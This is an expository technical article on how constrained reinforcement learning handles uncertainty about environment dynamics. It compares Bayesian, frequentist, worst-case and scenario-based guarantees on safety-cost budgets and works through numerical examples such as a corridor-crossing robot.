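# Bayesian and distributionally robust treatments of uncertain dynamics in constrained reinforcement learning

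## What can go wrong with a safety constraint when the dynamics are uncertain?

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions one after another and learns from the rewards that follow. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep an expected cost, such as its number of collisions or its energy use, at or below a budget. Whether a way of acting stays within the budget depends on the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome after each action. Engineers rarely know these probabilities, so they estimate them from logged data or rely on a simulator, and either can be inaccurate. An accurate model can also become wrong as the environment changes. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose equipment ages or fails.

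Two families of methods address this difficulty, both starting from the same decision problem. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the possible dynamics and require the constraint to hold for most of that distribution. Robust methods fix a set of possible dynamics and require the constraint to hold for every member. Distributionally robust methods instead use a set of probability distributions and require the constraint to hold under each one.

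### Decision problems with a budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions under chance. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a transition model $P$. The transition model gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine this probability, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Running $\pi$ under $P$ produces a random sequence of states and actions, and the discounted return is the expected sum of its rewards:

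$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a budget $d$. The discounted cost $C_P(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with $c$ in place of $r$. In the formulation of Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the budget:

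$$\max_\pi\; J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_P(\pi) \le d.$$

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning work within this formalism, as *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. Many papers drop the subscript $P$ because they assume one fixed environment. It is needed here because the whole difficulty is that the true transition model $P^*$ is unknown. The policy must satisfy $C_{P^*}(\pi) \le d$, but a planner can only check $C_{\hat P}(\pi) \le d$, where $\hat P$ is an estimate of $P^*$.

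### Randomness and ignorance

The budget in a CMDP limits the average cost over runs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a policy can collide in about one run out of twenty and still meet a budget of 0.05 (ignoring discounting), so one collision is not enough to tell whether the policy is acceptable. Knowing $P^*$ exactly would not remove this randomness.

Model uncertainty is different from randomness in the transitions. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference with two experiments in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the experimenter picks a single MDP and runs the same policy in it several times. The returns vary because the transitions are random. In the second, the experimenter draws several MDPs from a distribution, runs the policy many times in each, and records only the average return for each MDP. The spread of those averages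 reflects uncertainty about which MDP is the true one.

For a constraint on expected cost, the expectation inside $C_P(\pi)$ already averages over the randomness within runs. Each candidate model $P$ therefore gives a single expected cost, and model uncertainty means not knowing which of these costs is the true one. More data reduces this uncertainty but not the randomness within runs. The two are easy to confuse because the same statistical tools are used for both. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that the financial measure "value at risk", a percentile of outcomes, usually describes randomness within a known model, while a similar measure in Bayesian reinforcement learning describes the spread across models.

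### How a small error in the dynamics grows

Suppose that for every state and action the probabilities in $\hat P$ and $P^*$ differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. At most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability then sits on the wrong next states. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 and 1. A classical result, the simulation lemma, bounds the damage for any fixed policy:

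$$|C_{\hat P}(\pi) - C_{P^*}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the simulation lemma for rewards, and the same result holds for costs. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) adapts the lemma to CMDPs and shows that it applies separately to the reward and each cost.

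The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, enters the bound twice. One factor is only the scale of the problem, since a policy that receives 1 at every step accumulates $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The other comes from compounding, because a wrong step leads to a wrong state, from which all later predictions are wrong too. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) separates the two by writing the lemma as $\gamma\epsilon V_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. Relative to $V_{\max}$, the error grows by a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. Errors in the one-step reward or cost do not compound like this, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are mild next to errors in the transition model. In a safety problem, misjudging the probability of a collision is therefore usually worse than misjudging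 its cost by a similar amount.

A two-state example shows the growth in numbers. It is a cost version of the construction that Lobel and Parr use to prove their bound. A robot sits in a safe state where it pays nothing. Under $\hat P$ it stays there for ever, so its predicted cost is 0. Under $P^*$ it slips with probability $q = 0.001$ per step into a collision, which costs 1 and ends the run. The true discounted cost is

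$$\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)} \approx 0.09 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99.$$

An error of 0.001 in a transition probability produces an error of 0.09 in the expected cost. The policy looks perfectly safe under the model, but its true cost exceeds the budget of 0.05 by 80%. If the collision instead left the robot in a state that costs 1 at every later step, the true cost would be 9.0 out of a possible 100.

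One might respond by subtracting the bound from the budget as a safety margin. With the simulation lemma in its usual form this quickly becomes useless. Lobel and Parr observe that its proof lets the two models misplace a fresh $\epsilon/2$ of probability at every step, even after the misplaced amounts add up to more than all the probability there is. Their own bound, for a cost that the planner knows exactly, is

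$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)},$$

and the persistent version of the example attains it exactly, so no smaller bound holds in general. With the same slip probability and $\gamma = 0.999$, the usual lemma allows an error of 999 out of a possible 1,000, and the tight bound allows 500. Even the tight figure would rule out almost any policy. A margin that only uses the size of the error, and ignores which errors are plausible and which states the policy visits, pays for protection that it mostly does not need.

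### Why an optimised policy lands on the errors

The simulation lemma bounds the worst-case error for a fixed policy. If someone chose the policy before looking at the data, its estimated cost could be too high or too low, and many of these errors would be harmless. But an optimiser compares many policies and keeps one that looks good, so it tends to select a policy whose cost has been underestimated.

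*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decisions in general. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, reproduces the paper's illustration, in which three options each have a true value of zero and each value estimate carries independent, unbiased noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85, so the option chosen for its high estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. Similarly, the option with the lowest estimated cost tends to cost more than its estimate.

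When a planner uses limited data to check many routes against a safety budget, it can find one that appears safe even if none is. For example, if ten routes each have a true collision probability of 0.06 and the budget is 0.05, none of them is acceptable. But with 100 independent trial runs of each route, any one route has a 0.44 probability of showing five or fewer collisions and so appearing to meet the budget. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is above 0.99. If riskier routes are also faster, the search for reward also favors risky routes whose collision probability the data understate.

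Gao and colleagues measured this bias in constrained reinforcement learning. They trained agents with two standard algorithms and compared each agent's predicted future cost with its average cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across environments. The noise came from the neural network that predicts the cost, not from a fitted transition model, so the experiment is evidence for the selection effect but gives little information about its size in model-based planning.

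Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give reasons to doubt that better models are enough to solve this problem. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. Following common practice, they fitted a predictive model, optimised the policy on it and used a model to evaluate the result. The estimated employment gain was around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can appear even when the models are accurate and well calibrated, and even when the evaluation uses a second model trained on separate data. Slight misspecification biases a model systematically, and so does regularisation, which pulls a model towards simple predictions to avoid overfitting. Splitting the data cannot remove a bias that both models share. Their study measures a benefit and has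 no safety constraint, but the mechanism does not depend on either feature. Checking $C_{\hat P}(\pi) \le d$ on the same $\hat P$ that produced $\pi$ is therefore weak evidence that $\pi$ satisfies the constraint under the true dynamics.

The policy and the accuracy of the model also affect each other. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the gap between predicted and true cost exactly equals the expected sum of one-step prediction errors along the policy's path in the real environment. A model that is accurate on average over the logged data can therefore be badly wrong for a policy that takes a different path. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how aggressive optimisation moves the policy away from the region where the estimates are reliable, which makes the estimates worse and gives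 the optimiser more error to exploit.

### Three promises about the same constraint

A method that accounts for model uncertainty must provide a guarantee about $C_{P^*}(\pi)$ without knowing $P^*$. Three kinds of guarantee are common, and papers often call all of them "safe" or "robust". Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the dataset and $\delta$ a small failure probability that the user will tolerate.

The Bayesian promise is about models, given the data. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each transition model is before the data come in. Bayes' rule weights each model by how well it predicts the observed transitions, and the result is the posterior. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a small example in which ten observed transitions out of one state led 3, 2 and 5 times to three possible next states. Their prior treats all probability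 vectors as equally plausible, and in effect adds one imaginary observation of each outcome. The posterior means are then 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, near the true values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. For a constraint, the promise reads

$$\Pr\big(C_P(\pi) \le d \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the dataset stays fixed and $P$ varies according to the posterior. A credible region is a set of models that holds a stated share of the posterior, such as 95%.

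The frequentist promise is about datasets, given the true model. It treats $P^*$ as fixed and imagines that someone collects the data again and again. If $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the policy that the method returns from dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the promise is

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big(C_{P^*}(\pi_{\mathcal{D}}) \le d \,\big|\, P^*\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every possible } P^*.$$

A 95% confidence region is a set of models computed from the data by a rule whose regions would contain the true dynamics $P^*$ in 95% of repeated data collections. The 95% is a property of the rule, since the region computed from any one log either contains $P^*$ or does not.

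Petrik and Russell note that under Bayesian assumptions the true model is random and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset, whereas in the frequentist approach the dataset is random and the guarantee is conditional on the true model. They prove the same kind of bound in both forms, a lower bound on return that holds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. (A cost constraint needs an upper bound on cost instead.) In the example of the ten routes, a separate test of each route has a modest chance of error, but the planner chooses among ten results, any of which could be wrong. A bound that holds for all policies at once addresses this optimiser's curse because it also holds for whichever policy the optimiser picks. The Bayesian guarantee handles selection differently. It is conditional on the data, so the choice of policy adds no further error, provided that the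 prior was sound.

The worst-case promise contains no probability at all. The user chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of transition models, and the method returns a policy with

$$C_P(\pi) \le d \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The worst-case guarantee is a mathematical fact about $\mathcal{U}$, and anyone can verify it without interacting with the real environment. It applies to that environment only if $P^* \in \mathcal{U}$, because then $C_{P^*}(\pi)$ can be no larger than the worst cost in the set. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how $\mathcal{U}$ was chosen. If $\mathcal{U}$ is a 95% confidence region, the guarantee becomes a frequentist one with $\delta = 0.05$, and if it is a 95% credible region, the guarantee becomes a Bayesian one. If an engineer picked a range of friction coefficients that seemed generous, or a distance from $\hat P$ that gave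 good results in simulation, the guarantee has no known probability of holding in the real environment.

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ that contains $P^*$ is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because a policy can stay within its budget in the real environment even when $\mathcal{U}$ excludes $P^*$.

A set that contains only $\hat P$ gives no protection, but a larger set is not always the prudent choice, because a set that contains every transition model can rule out every useful policy. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show how easily a Bayesian method can reach that extreme. The usual posterior for transition probabilities, a Dirichlet distribution, gives some small plausibility to every possible probability vector. If the user sets $\delta = 0$, the method must guard against all of them, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the resulting criterion useless.

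### A corridor with two collisions in the log

A robot reaches its goal by crossing a corridor where people walk. Of 100 logged crossings, 2 ended in a collision. Assume that crossings are independent and that each has the same unknown collision probability $p$. A collision has cost 1, any other outcome has cost 0, and the budget is 0.05. If we treat a crossing as a single step, discounting has no effect and $C_P(\pi) = p$ for the policy that crosses. This reduces the transition model to one number, so the example leaves out how errors compound over time.

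The observed collision rate is 0.02, well inside the budget. But a corridor with $p = 0.06$, which exceeds the budget, would produce at most two collisions in about 6% of logs of this length. May the operator deploy the crossing policy?

In a Bayesian treatment, the operator chooses a prior for $p$ and checks whether $\Pr(p \le 0.05 \mid \text{2 collisions in 100}) \ge 1-\delta$. In a frequentist treatment, the operator uses a rule that approves the policy with probability at most $\delta$ over possible logs whenever $p$ exceeds 0.05. In a worst-case treatment, the operator chooses an interval of values for $p$ and approves the policy only if the interval's upper end is at most 0.05. The log alone does not determine the prior, $\delta$, or the width of the interval.

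## How does a posterior over models become a safety constraint?

Each transition model gives a policy one expected cost, so a posterior over models gives the policy a distribution over expected costs. To turn this distribution into a safety constraint, the user must choose which feature of it has to stay within the budget. That choice determines which policies count as safe and whether a computer can find the best of them in reasonable time.

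### From transition counts to a distribution over costs

For an environment with finitely many states, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution. Take one state and one action, and let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the probabilities of the $K$ possible next states. The density of a Dirichlet prior is proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2-1} \cdots p_K^{\alpha_K-1}.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is the number of imaginary observations of next state $i$. Petrik and Russell set every $\alpha_i$ to 1 in their example. If the log contains $n_i$ real transitions to state $i$, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_i + n_i$ in place of $\alpha_i$.

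The simplest approach gives every state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet posterior, but then transitions logged in one state carry no information about any other state. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, consider hierarchical models more practical because they generalise between states even when there are far fewer logged transitions than states. A user can also put the posterior on a few parameters that govern the transitions. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an inventory problem where the distribution of demand is unknown.

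Once someone draws a model $P$ from the posterior, the cost of a policy follows from a system of linear equations:

$$C_P(\pi) = \mu^\top (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} c^\pi.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution over starting states, $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $c^\pi$ lists the expected one-step cost in each state. Many draws of $P$ give many draws of the cost.

Planning in a single model built from the posterior means takes less computation, but it can get even the average cost wrong. Suppose a robot is stuck in rubble and incurs a cost of 1 per step until it gets free, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The probability of staying stuck at each step is either 0.9 or 1, and the posterior gives each value a probability of one half. The two expected costs are 9.2 and 100, so the average is 54.6. In the mean model the robot stays stuck with probability 0.95, and the expected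 cost is only 16.8. The mean model underestimates the average because it ignores that the unknown probability is the same at every step, so if it is 1, the robot never gets free.

### Four constraints on the same posterior

The table lists four constraints a user might impose, with $d = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The third column uses a made-up posterior in which 90% of the models give a cost of 0 and 10% give a cost of 0.4. The last column uses the corridor with 2 collisions in 100 crossings and a uniform prior on the collision probability.

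| Constraint | Condition | Made-up posterior | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[C_P(\pi)] \le d$ | average 0.04, passes | average 0.029, passes |
| Chance constraint over models | $P_{\text{post}}(C_P(\pi) \le d) \ge 1-\delta$ | 90% within budget, fails | 89% within budget, fails |
| CVaR over models | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C_P(\pi)) \le d$ | 0.4, fails | 0.073, fails |
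| Every model in the support | $C_P(\pi) \le d$ for every possible $P$ | 0.4, fails | 1, fails |

In the made-up posterior, the true cost has a one-in-ten probability of being 0.4, eight times the budget, but the harmless models bring the average down to 0.04, which is within the budget. The chance constraint rules out this policy because it limits the probability of exceeding the budget, but it doesn't account for the size of the excess. With $\delta = 0.1$ the same policy would pass, even if the cost under the bad models were 40 instead of 0.4.

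Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account. Over models, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta$ is the average cost in the worst fraction $\delta$ of the posterior. A definition that also works when several models share the same cost is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\big[\max(C - t, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

where the minimum is at the $1-\delta$ percentile of the cost. Papers differ in their notation, and some use the symbol for the risk level to mean $1-\delta$.

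The constraints become stricter down the table, except that neither of the first two implies the other. If a policy costs 0 under 96% of the models and 2 under the other 4%, it passes the chance constraint at 95% although its average cost is 0.08. A policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the first two, because the average cost over the worst models is at least as high as both the overall average and the $1-\delta$ percentile.

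The last constraint applies to every model in the posterior's support, meaning every model the posterior does not rule out. A Dirichlet posterior rules out none, so one way to make the constraint usable is to enforce it only for a finite set of models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method by Bertuccelli and coauthors that places these models around the posterior mean, at distances that shrink as data accumulate. Random draws can also supply the set, but Bertuccelli and coauthors found that a very large number of draws is needed to represent the posterior adequately.

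### Chance constraints over runs

"Chance constraint" has another meaning in this literature. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require that

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over runs in one environment and the sum is the cost of a single run. A chance constraint over models instead limits the expected cost, and its probability measures ignorance of the environment.

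A policy can satisfy either of these constraints and violate the other. Suppose the environment is known exactly, and 20% of runs incur a cost of 0.2 while the rest incur none. The expected cost is 0.04, so the policy meets all four constraints in the table, but 20% of runs exceed the budget of 0.05. If instead 3% of runs incur a cost of 10 and the rest incur none, 97% of runs stay within the budget, but the expected cost is 0.3, which exceeds it.

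A constraint over runs still needs protection against errors in the model. Lu and Yi provide it by computing, step by step, the highest probability of exceeding the budget over a confidence region around the estimated transitions. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) uses one risk measure for variation between runs and another for uncertainty about the model. In its example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. Han and colleagues prefer to compute that average under each plausible distribution and then average the results over the worst half of the distributions, rather than blend the distributions into one and look at its poorest 5%. In a constraint on expected cost, the risk measure over runs is an ordinary average, so the only remaining choice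 is how to treat the models.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the corresponding problem for returns. Their percentile criterion selects a policy together with a guaranteed return $y$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{post}}\big(J_P(\pi) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

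Behzadian and colleagues note that setting $\delta = 0$ gives the worst case and $\delta = 0.5$ gives the median return. They add that the guarantee $y$ is useful in itself, because an operator who finds it too low can collect more data before deployment.

Delage and Mannor showed that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. With a finite list of models, one source of the difficulty is that the optimiser may ignore any group of models that holds at most $\delta$ of the posterior probability, and there are many such groups. *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) notes that the problem remains NP-hard even when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. If the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian, however, the problem becomes convex and standard solvers can handle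 it.

For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor use an approximation. Let $\hat P^\pi$ be the posterior mean of the transition matrix, $\tilde P$ the deviation of the drawn matrix from that mean, and $\hat X = (I-\gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}$. Then

$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} = \hat X + \gamma \hat X \tilde P \hat X + \gamma^2 \hat X \tilde P \hat X \tilde P \hat X + \cdots$$

Averaging over the posterior removes the second term, since the deviations average to zero. The third term depends only on posterior variances and covariances, which can be computed from the counts. Dropping the later terms gives an approximate posterior mean of the return, and the method picks the policy that maximises it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state that if $N$ is the smallest number of observations for any state-action pair and $\delta \le 0.5$, the policy is guaranteed to be within $O(1/\sqrt{\delta N})$ of the best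 percentile.

Maximising an average nearly solves a percentile problem, even though $\delta$ does not appear in the average, because the spread of the posterior shrinks. The standard deviation of the return across models falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, and by Chebyshev's inequality the $\delta$ percentile is at most about $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations below the mean. With enough data, the percentile is therefore close to the mean for every policy.

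In a safety problem, $N$, the number of times the least-tried action was taken in the least-visited state, may be very small because people who collect data tend to avoid dangerous actions. If nobody has tried one of these actions, $N = 0$ and the bound guarantees nothing. The approximate objective is also non-convex, although Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global optimisation methods find useful policies. Mannor considered problems with about 1,000 states tractable with the solvers of 2007.

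CVaR is easier to optimise than a percentile in some settings. Chen and Bowling's approach, as described by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, draws models from the posterior, keeps those in which the policy performs worst, and averages over them. For a fixed number of steps, its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions for a family of criteria that includes CVaR and the worst case but not the percentile. When transitions are uncertain, however, the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the best policy may depend on the whole history.

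### What changes when the percentile applies to cost

For cost, the bad outcomes lie in the upper tail of the distribution. Deciding whether any policy satisfies $C_P(\pi) \le d$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$ is no easier than the percentile problem for reward. If each reward is set to minus the cost, such a policy exists exactly when the percentile criterion can reach $y = -d$.

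Mannor's slides include an example about replacing a machine that wears out. Most repairs have a mean cost of 130 with a variance of 1, while one of the other costs has a mean of 100 but a variance of 800. The second cost is lower on average, but the first is lower at the 95th percentile, at about 132 compared with 147.

The more important change is that the budget $d$ is fixed in advance, so a cost constraint may rule out every policy, whereas in the percentile criterion $y$ can drop until some policy reaches it. An approximation error that leaves the guaranteed return slightly below the best possible is usually acceptable, but one that leaves the 95th percentile of cost slightly above $d$ violates the constraint. Replacing the percentile with the posterior mean is especially risky under a cost constraint. If higher cost brings higher return, the optimiser will raise the mean cost to $d$,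 and roughly half of the posterior can then be over budget.

A margin can correct for this. If the cost has posterior mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the user can require $m + k\sigma \le d$. For $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 1.64 for a normal distribution and 4.36 under a version of Chebyshev's inequality that holds for any distribution. In the corridor $m = 0.029$ and $\sigma = 0.017$, so the two rules give 0.057 and 0.102 for the 95th percentile, whose exact value is 0.061. The normal rule gives too little protection because the posterior has a long tail towards high collision probabilities, and the general rule rejects many policies that meet the constraint. Behzadian and colleagues instead approximate the percentile for returns by protecting the policy against every model in a set that holds $1-\delta$ of the posterior.

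### Checking a policy on sampled models

Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. Suppose we fix a policy, then draw 59 models from the posterior, compute the policy's cost in each, and find that all 59 costs are within the budget. If the policy met the budget on less than 95% of the posterior, the probability of this result would be below $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The check therefore gives 95% confidence that the policy meets the chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$.

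The two 95% figures measure different things. The first is a share of the posterior and reflects the uncertainty about the environment that remains after seeing the log. The second is the confidence level over the random draws, and more computation can bring it as close to 100% as the user likes. More draws don't add information about the real corridor or correct a bad prior.

Requiring every sample to pass can reject a policy that satisfies the constraint. For example, a policy that meets its budget in 97% of the posterior satisfies the constraint but has only a 17% probability of passing on all 59 samples. The user can instead draw 93 models and allow one failure, with the same confidence.

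This all assumes that the policy was fixed before the models were drawn. An optimiser with access to the 59 models can select a policy that stays within budget in all of them by chance. An environment with 20 states and two actions has $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. Suppose each exceeds the budget with 20% posterior probability. A given policy then stays within budget in all 59 models with a probability of about two in a million. If the policies failed independently of each other, the probability that at least one passed would be about 87%, and the optimiser would return it as safe.

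The simplest remedy is to draw a second set of models after the optimisation. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn a policy on one set of environments, such as a drone's surroundings in different winds, and certify it on another. Excluding the worst few environments from the certificate improves the performance guarantee but raises the bound on the risk of missing it. They know each environment only through sampled runs, so the certificate must also account for sampling error. A new environment may require another day of flying, whereas drawing new models from a posterior takes only computing time. The second set is no longer an independent test if the user keeps adjusting the policy until it passes.

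Another remedy is to correct for the number of policies searched. Drawing 329 models instead of 59 is enough to cover all $2^{20}$ policies at once with 95% confidence, because the required number of models grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. This correction does not work directly for randomised policies, because there are infinitely many of them.

### What the scenario approach adds

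The scenario approach uses the same samples to optimise a policy and to derive a guarantee for it. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) replace a chance constraint over models with one ordinary constraint for each sampled model. They warn that policies with unlimited memory would overfit, doing best on the sampled models but worse on new ones.

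The theory relies on the fact that most sampled models do not affect the solution. Removing one of them usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and only a few samples are binding. In a convex problem with $m$ decision variables and a unique solution, at most $m$ samples are binding. The probability that the solution breaks its constraint in more than $\delta$ of the posterior is then at most

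$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{M}{i}\, \delta^i (1-\delta)^{M-i}$$

for $M$ samples. With $m = 1$ this is $(1-\delta)^M$, which again gives 59 samples. With $m = 10$ the user needs 311. *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning* (2018) uses results of this type to choose the smallest sufficient number of samples, because every sample adds constraints and makes the optimisation harder.

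Finding a policy that works in several models at once is generally a non-convex problem, so the bound above does not apply directly. Rickard and colleagues use a later result by Garatti and Campi, in which the guarantee is weaker when more samples are binding, meaning that the policy depends on them. The result does not require knowing the distribution that produced the models.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) obtains tight bounds from several thousand samples, and the number needed does not depend on the number of states or uncertain parameters. But the method checks each sampled model separately, as *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) notes. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it therefore guarantees only that a suitable policy exists for most models, and that policy may differ from one model to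 the next. An operator who does not know the true model needs a single policy that works in most of the possible models.

### Bayesian risk MDPs

A Bayesian risk MDP avoids the hard percentile problem by applying a risk measure at every step. Wang and Zhou define the value of a state under a policy by the equation

$$V(s) = \rho_{P}\Big( r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V(s') \Big),$$

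where $\rho_P$ is a risk measure over models drawn from the posterior, such as the average over the worst 5%. For a cost, $r$ becomes $c$ and the worst models are those with the highest cost. The equation has a unique solution, which dynamic programming can find by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

The equation is convenient, but it treats the model as if it were redrawn at every step, whereas the real environment has one set of dynamics throughout. If $\rho$ is a plain average, this is equivalent to planning in the mean model, which gave the stuck robot a cost of 16.8 when the posterior average was 54.6. A nested cost below $d$ therefore does not guarantee that even the average cost is below $d$.

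With a cautious risk measure, the error can go the other way. Suppose a route has ten legs, and each leg independently has a 5% posterior probability of a cost of 1 and otherwise has a cost of 0. Ignoring discounting, applying $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ at every leg gives a total of 10, because it counts the bad case every time. Applying $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ once to the route's total cost gives 2.25.

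Wang and Zhou calculate how far the nested value is below the true value when there are many data. Their result covers a fixed deterministic policy with known rewards, a Dirichlet posterior and CVaR. If $N$ is now the total number of observed transitions, the average shortfall in each state is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma\, k_\delta}{\sqrt N}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\sigma, \qquad k_\delta = \frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\big)}{\delta}.$$

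A state's entry in $\sigma$ is large if the value of the next state varies a lot or the log contains few transitions from that state. The functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and $k_\delta$ is 0.80 for the worst half of the posterior and 2.06 for the worst 5%. Four times as much data halves the shortfall, so caution decreases automatically as the log grows.

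The nested value's error also has a random part with mean zero, so the value can still be too high for a single dataset. This becomes less likely as the number of uncertain states grows, because the shortfalls add up while the random errors partly cancel. With one uncertain state, the shortfall is about 2 standard deviations of the random part, and with 25 equally important ones it is about 10. The nested value overestimates costs by the same amounts, so a budget that seems easy to meet in a small problem can become impossible to meet in a large one.

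The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the costly event is rare. In the corridor, adding 2.06 posterior standard deviations to the posterior mean gives a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 0.064, but the exact value is 0.073.

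## Why are Bayesian credible regions larger than the constraint needs?

Optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard, so the usual approach solves a worst-case problem instead. The user builds a credible region of transition models that holds $1-\delta$ of the posterior, then finds the policy with the best return under the worst model in the region. That return is a valid guarantee, but it is usually lower than the posterior justifies. Most work on the problem concerns returns, where a guarantee is a lower bound, so it needs some care when applied to costs, where a guarantee is an upper bound.

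### Building the region

Petrik and Russell build a separate region for each state-action pair. They draw many vectors of next-state probabilities from the posterior, average them, and compute each draw's $L_1$ distance from the average, which is the sum of the absolute differences. The region is a ball around the average, with its radius $\psi$ set so that only a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws fall outside it, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Each ball misses the true probabilities with posterior probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, so all $SA$ balls contain them with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

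The planner then computes a value $v(s)$ for each state, meaning the discounted return that the policy can guarantee from there, by repeating the update

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, p^\top v \big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the ball. The minimum is easy to find: take $\psi/2$ of the probability away from the next states with the highest values and give it to the one with the lowest.

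The frequentist counterpart relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $n$ bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever the true distribution. Its ball has the observed frequencies as its centre and the radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of logged transitions from the state-action pair. The factor $2^S$ appears because the $L_1$ distance is large whenever any group of next states has too much probability, and there are $2^S$ groups. With 50 states, 5 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the radius is 0.93, which lets the worst case move almost half of the probability. Shrinking the radius to 0.2 takes about 2,160 transitions per pair, or 540,000 in total, and doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the total.

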